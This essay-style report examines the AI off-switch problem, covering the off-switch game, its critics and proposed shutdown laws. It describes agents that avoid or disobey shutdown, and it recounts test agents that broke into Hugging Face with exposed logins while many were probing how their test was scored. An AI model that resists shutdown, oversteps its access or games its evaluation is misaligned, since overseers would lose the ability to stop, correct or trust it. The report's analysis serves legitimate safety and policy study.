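Designers could build only agents that maximise expected value, but Neth thinks this would have a drawback, since many people are cautious about risk and may want their agents to be too. Even an agent that meets Good's conditions can refuse to defer if it might misread the person's answer.

Suppose an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If her answer is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob asks only if e is below about 1.2 percent. At any error rate above zero, Rob will book without asking if it is confident enough that Alice would want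 the hotel.

Neth also distinguishes between learning Alice's answer and deferring to it. If her answers are wrong 2 percent of the time, doing what she says is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then letting Rob decide is worth 40, because he would book the hotel whatever she said. A robot can therefore be willing to listen to an order and still disobey it.

Milli and colleagues would say that a robot should sometimes disobey. A self-driving car should not let a child switch it to manual control by accident, and a robot that always obeys can never do better than the person giving the orders. Neth accepts this for a robot whose initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's goals correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard. Rob estimates that little would be lost by booking without asking,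 and the danger is that this estimate is wrong.

The game also leaves out the time and money that asking takes. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up each mug or rinses each plate. Such a robot would be obedient but nearly useless. In the payments example, the agent would stop asking if each interruption cost the company more than 4,000 euros. An agent that acts without asking isn't necessarily dangerous, because it can still stop when told to. In the original game, though, the agent can't act without asking unless it also bypasses the switch.

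### When the robot knows more than the person

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that even a robot that shares the person's goals may do better by avoiding the switch.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files and has either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. The assistant has code that works on only one version. The person knows the version but not the code, and the assistant knows the code but not the version. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

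| Person's version | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has only the version to go on. Running unknown code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the person permits it only on version 2.0, which is worth an average of 1 over all four combinations. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, because the person can then infer from being asked that the code is for version 2.0.

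Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks if the person can see only the first digit, but if the person can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. Letting the assistant send a short message first can also make it defer less.

The problem disappears if the assistant can share everything it has seen with the human, because it can then always defer without loss. This would be difficult for a payments agent that has read 10,000 invoices, since no clerk could read them all before answering.

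Garber and colleagues argue that a robot that avoids the off switch only when this benefits the person can still be a concern, because the payoffs in such a model may leave out things that people care about, possibly including the ability to stop the machine. They don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### Dietterich's bug

Dietterich asked about a system with a bug, and the bug may be in the part that represents uncertainty. For example, a rounding error could turn a 1 percent doubt into zero, and the last row of the payments table shows the result. The off-switch game therefore cannot replace a switch outside the system.

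Suppose that, in Carey's example, engineers hard-code the robot that has the wrong sign to shut down whenever it receives the order. The person first tells the robot to take the safe action. A sound robot obeys and earns 1. A faulty one starts on the risky action, and the person shuts it down, which earns 0. The average is 0.9, whereas it was negative without the hard-coded stop. But if the faulty robot can find a route on which the order can't reach it, it will take that route, and the average will be negative again.

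Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". Carey instead recommends a small shutdown module that can override everything else and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The rest of the system should have no incentive to damage or avoid the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the system's goals are wrong. Chemical plants have similar separate safety systems, but their engineers don't have to design incentives for the plant.

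Uncertainty about what people want could still make an agent that works properly less likely to interfere with its off switch. But the company shouldn't rely on this when it designs the switch, because the fault that makes a stop necessary may also have removed the agent's uncertainty.

### Could a language model work this way?

Neither Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nor the critics discussed here tested the idea on a large language model. They used proofs, worked examples and small simulations, such as one by Milli and colleagues in which robots chose between ten actions. Their results don't show whether the idea would work in a system like the payments agent.

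It isn't obvious how to build uncertainty about a goal into a language model. Developers train these models by adjusting them towards outputs that score well, and according to Astral Codex Ten, that process has no natural place to insert such uncertainty. Neth likewise notes that nothing in the models' design obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. Russell replied that the difficulty applies only to systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly. His example was AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves.

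The payments agent already has a programmable harness. The harness could prompt the model for the probability that the company wants a payment, calculate whether waiting is worthwhile, and hold the payment if it is. This would apply the off-switch game outside the model, but it would be only as reliable as the model's estimates. If the model were confidently wrong about credit notes, the harness would let the payment through.

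In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic also cites doubt about the model's values as a reason for Claude to accept correction, but it asks Claude to do so even when Claude is confident that it is right. A robot with that confidence in the off-switch game has no reason to wait for the human's decision.

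## Who may order a shutdown, and what does the law require?

The company that runs an AI system can usually stop it without anyone's permission. The law matters when the company doesn't know it should stop the system, or doesn't want to. As of early December 2026, the EU's AI Act contains a duty to provide an off switch for certain uses of AI, but neither the US Congress nor California has passed a law that requires one. The US government has nevertheless used an export law to switch off two widely used models.

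### The stop button in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a clerk who has no permission to suspend the system would not meet that standard.

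The Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for. Paying invoices is not on its list of high-risk uses, so the Act probably does not require the payments agent to have a stop button. For listed uses, the Act requires oversight proportionate to the risk but sets no deadline for the system to halt.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

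The user of the system controls the stop button that Article 14 requires. Article 93 gives regulators something closer to an off switch. It lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. But this power was designed for supervising a market, not for responding to an emergency that develops within hours.

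### Stopping a model with export controls

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in practice shut both models down worldwide for eighteen days. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein criticised the order in a Lawfare article, summarised by Small Wars Journal, arguing that the US government has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national-security asset but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use that power.

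Export controls are also badly suited to stopping a faulty system, because they govern who may receive a technology. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, both models would have kept running for Americans. That might make sense if the danger is what foreigners will learn or build, but a malfunctioning model would do the same damage for an American customer.

### California's first attempt

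California came close to requiring an off switch in 2024. SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers of the largest models to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training. A full shutdown meant halting training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies other people had downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

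The idea then disappeared for two years. Newsom had asked a group of experts to suggest other safeguards, and their report supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety information, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

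An analysis of SB 53 for the California Assembly quotes a warning that measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared.

After the incidents of summer 2026, Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. Five days later he named the technology executive Jason Goldman and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich as advisers. They were to consider, among other things, whether companies should have to build an emergency shutoff and accept independent inspectors on their premises, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

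### What California's experts recommended

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the recommendations the state published on 18 November. Under these recommendations, companies would have to develop verified procedures for containing their models and shutting them down if necessary, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

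Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) notes that the report describes several layers of intervention rather than a simple on-off switch. Companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours.

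The most useful of these proposals may be to require developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down. At Waterfall and Buncefield, a safety device was nominally in place but failed when people needed it. However, the value of a demonstration depends on who judges it. Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, because they want the companies to keep working with them. The experts therefore suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself.

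The power to overrule a company that refuses to stop its agents is less relevant to the July break-in, because OpenAI did not refuse. For weeks its staff did not realise they needed to stop the agents, and a state official would have known even less.

None of this is law yet. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that on 1 December Newsom promised another executive order to let state agencies begin the administrative work before any bill passes. Four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom would like a special session, because laws passed in one could take effect immediately, but the decision will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has said he wants to put "real shutdown authority into the law".

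A California law could have effects far beyond the state because some of the largest AI companies are based there. An order to shut down one of their models could cut off customers in Paris as well as in Sacramento, much as the June order did.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, prepared with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Lieu introduced it in Congress on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. The provisions below come from the draft dated 13 July, which Lieu's office published.

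The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties under it only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one
- it offers the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year

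The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

A covered company must be able to do four things:

1. stop the model from producing output
2. end users' access to it
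3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
4. shut the system down

The draft does not explain how the first differs from the last. The third could be the most useful in practice. If thousands of payments agents began to mistake credit notes for invoices, the AI company could suspend that pattern of use without interrupting its other customers' service, provided it could recognise the pattern.

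The Secretary must also consider requiring milder steps, matched to how severe and immediate the risk is. A company might slow the model down, limit its computing power, disable one capability, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. But the bill only obliges the Secretary to consider these steps, so the final rules could leave them out. The Secretary must also weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

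### When could the government step in?

The Secretary may issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- a system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
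- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system escapes control, which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Examples of the last include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights without permission.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company then has to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. Preserving the weights lets investigators study the model and lets the company restart it later. The government must check for itself that the company carried out the order, through an audit, an inspection or data from the system. This is a sensible way to find out whether a kill switch worked.

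A company that disagrees has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to reply, after which silence counts as a refusal. The model stays off in the meantime, so a mistaken order could last a week before the government had to answer. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

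Breaking the law's ordinary rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and breaking the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. The larger fine would be ruinous for the smallest companies covered. A company earning $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue. But a company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the fine and keep the model running. The government can also ask a court to intervene, which is the stronger threat against such a company.

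### Which systems would it reach?

The definitions leave several gaps, which are easiest to see by applying them to particular cases.

| Case | Does the draft cover it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company uses a powerful model only for its own work | No | It offers the model to nobody else |
| A company sells one model and keeps a stronger one for internal use | Unclear | The company has duties because of the first model, but they may not extend to the second |
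| A developer publishes a model's weights for download | Probably not | A download is not clearly a hosted service or anything similar |
| A cloud company runs that same model for paying customers | Yes, if it earns enough from it | It operates the model and offers it to others |
| A firm pays its suppliers with an AI agent | No | It only uses the system, though the company that supplies the model may have duties |

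The second case matters most, because companies test their newest models internally before releasing them. The bill requires a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include a model it has not released. A company could reply that the definition of a covered entity refers throughout to technology the entity offers to others. Congress could add a sentence to settle whether the bill covers unreleased models.

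Shutdowns are harder to enforce for models with downloadable weights. The Secretary must consider how developers make weights available when updating the definitions, so the rules could eventually extend to developers who publish them. Even if fined, however, those developers couldn't switch off copies on other people's computers.

The bill is also better suited to an AI system that resists human control than to one with an ordinary bug. In the earlier example, 10,000 companies each lose $500 an hour because a faulty update makes their payments agents misread credit notes. The agents are not hiding anything, resisting shutdown or clearly pursuing goals of their own, so the Secretary would probably have to wait for $100 million in damage. Losses reach that total after twenty hours, on Saturday afternoon, before anyone has added them up. This is close to the situation Dietterich described,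 and the government could act only after the economy had suffered.

### Would it have applied in July 2026?

The break-in at Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests, and the draft excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a test whose agents are attacking another company over the internet no longer fits that description well. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that its agents were still being tested, especially since most of those that joined the attack were trying to find out how the test was scored.

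The gap may be an accident, because the draft is dated the day Hugging Face cut off the agents, three days before the company announced the break-in and a week before OpenAI traced the break-in to its own test. A clearer rule would exclude events inside a test environment but cover any effect outside it, whatever the agents were doing when they got out.

Even with that change, the bill would have done little to speed up the response. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so a 15-day deadline would have given it until 4 August to report, but it had already shut down the last of the models by 29 July. Under the 48-hour limit that California's experts propose, the report would have been due by 22 July, in time for officials to ask why related models were still running.

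Supporters of the bill rely heavily on this incident. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) emphasises that the agents used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services, and that a person who did the same would be committing a felony. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can do serious damage outside the company testing them, but weaker evidence for requiring companies to have an off switch, because OpenAI already had one.

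Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, draws a similar conclusion. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that he prefers mandatory monitoring to a shutdown mechanism, and that he said AI systems cannot yet take over computers by themselves in a way that nobody can stop. He is right that monitoring was the greater weakness in July. But it would be unwise to wait until there are systems nobody can stop before requiring a shutdown mechanism. The agents had also already broken into another company's computers, although the models behind them ran on OpenAI's.

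### Who decides, and on what evidence?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who orders a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The existing power and the two main proposals differ on these points.

| Measure | Who orders the stop | What must have happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
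| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | Department of Commerce | No published standard for emergencies |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident |
| California's recommendations | The state | An emergency in which a company refuses to act |

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a related criticism of California's plan and of the SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal that three members of the House of Representatives outlined on 19 November. The Act would allow the government to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Like California's "emergency", that standard depends on the judgement of an official, who would have to decide under pressure with whatever evidence was available.

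A precise trigger has a different drawback. Anyone can check whether losses have reached $100 million, but only after the losses have occurred. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and stopping it would cost $500 million. Under the threshold rule described earlier, stopping it is worthwhile because doing so prevents $1 billion in damage on average. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, however, the Secretary could not order a shutdown on those grounds alone.

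The Act's other triggers allow earlier action, since concealment and loss of control count even if nobody has been harmed. But these triggers are much vaguer. An agent that deletes a user's emails after being told to ask first could count as pursuing an unintended goal. Millions of people use AI agents, so such incidents may happen every day, and the Secretary would almost always have one to cite. The main limit on the Secretary would be the requirement that the order be proportionate.

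Requiring stronger evidence for more severe orders could reduce the problem. An official might be able to pause a single use of a model for a day on reasonable suspicion, but need proof of serious harm, or a judge's approval, to keep a whole model off for a month. The bill includes milder steps that would suit such a scheme, but it currently applies the same test to every order, from suspending one account to shutting down a model.

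### Political misuse and attacks on the switch

A government that can switch off an AI model can also use that power against a company it dislikes. The Secretary of Homeland Security, a political appointee, would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the remedy and hear the first appeal. The company could not use the model during its appeal. Information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might never see the evidence.

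The bill offers some protection, since the Secretary must explain each order to Congress and a court can review it. The June order had none of the bill's safeguards, so a company might well be better off under the new law. But the bill would add a power without removing the older one, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could still use export controls.

Others fear that the switch itself will be dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes that view of the bill. A switch that can stop a model used by hospitals, banks and airlines would be a valuable target for a hostile government, which could disrupt them all by breaking into one system.

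How serious this is depends on who controls the switch. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would send a shutdown order to the company, which would keep control of its own systems. AI companies can already turn off their models, so the bill would not create the target, though it might require some companies to make the switch faster and easier to use.

An attacker could also forge a shutdown order, much as a stranger fooled an agent by copying its owner's display name. Employees whose company faces fines of up to $20 million a day might act before checking, and the draft includes no procedure for confirming that an order is genuine. Calling back on a known number and requiring approval from two people at the company would take a few minutes and prevent the simplest frauds.

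### What would stop along with the model?

A shutdown also harms people who did nothing wrong. In November 2026, a series of technical failures disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. According to Giella, US officials concluded that the failures were unrelated and were not a cyberattack. Although they were not AI shutdowns, they give some idea of how many people notice when a widely used system fails.

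The June order gave Anthropic ninety minutes to cut customers off. A company whose payments agent ran on one of the two models would barely have had time to finish a batch. If the agent handled 400 invoices a week, about 1,000 would have arrived over the eighteen days. At ten minutes each, paying them by hand would have taken about 170 hours, or more than four weeks' work for one clerk. A company with several clerks could have managed, but one that had dismissed its clerks when it bought the agent would have had to find another model or pay late.

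Customers can prepare for this more easily than the government can prevent it. Bureau of AI advises companies to document how to disable each important AI system, how long that takes and what else would break, and then to practise doing it. A company that already halts its payments agent for one afternoon a month would know most of the answers. It could also keep a second model ready to take over.

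Giving customers notice and a fallback could make a shutdown much less disruptive. Moving them to an earlier version, one of the steps in the AI Kill Switch Act, would keep most services running if only the new version were faulty. It would not help if both versions had the same fault, or if an attacker had stolen a login that worked with either. An order could also exempt hospitals and power companies for a few days, but that would leave the dangerous model running where it could do the most harm.

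### Rival bills and their prospects

The AI Emergency Button Act, one of several other proposals in Congress, would require developers to give people a way to shut their systems down in an emergency. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wrote the bill, and the Senate blocked it in September 2026.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would direct the government's standards institute to develop ways to track individual AI agents, verify who built and operates them, monitor them in real time, and grant or revoke their access. If a payments agent were faulty, such standards could be more useful than a switch that shuts off the whole model, because they would help people find that agent and stop it without interrupting anyone else. But standards and guidelines don't give any official the power to order a shutdown.

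Companies now give the government access to new models voluntarily, but Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would impose a compulsory National Security Agency review before release, backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Such a review might catch a dangerous model before anyone depends on it, when stopping it would be least disruptive.

Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports plans for laws that would require independent testing and clarify when companies are liable for harm. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats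 could instead attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could also create enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

A law written during a crisis might pass more easily, but legislators would have little time to work out who may order a shutdown, how a company can verify the order, and what happens to a hospital whose software stops.
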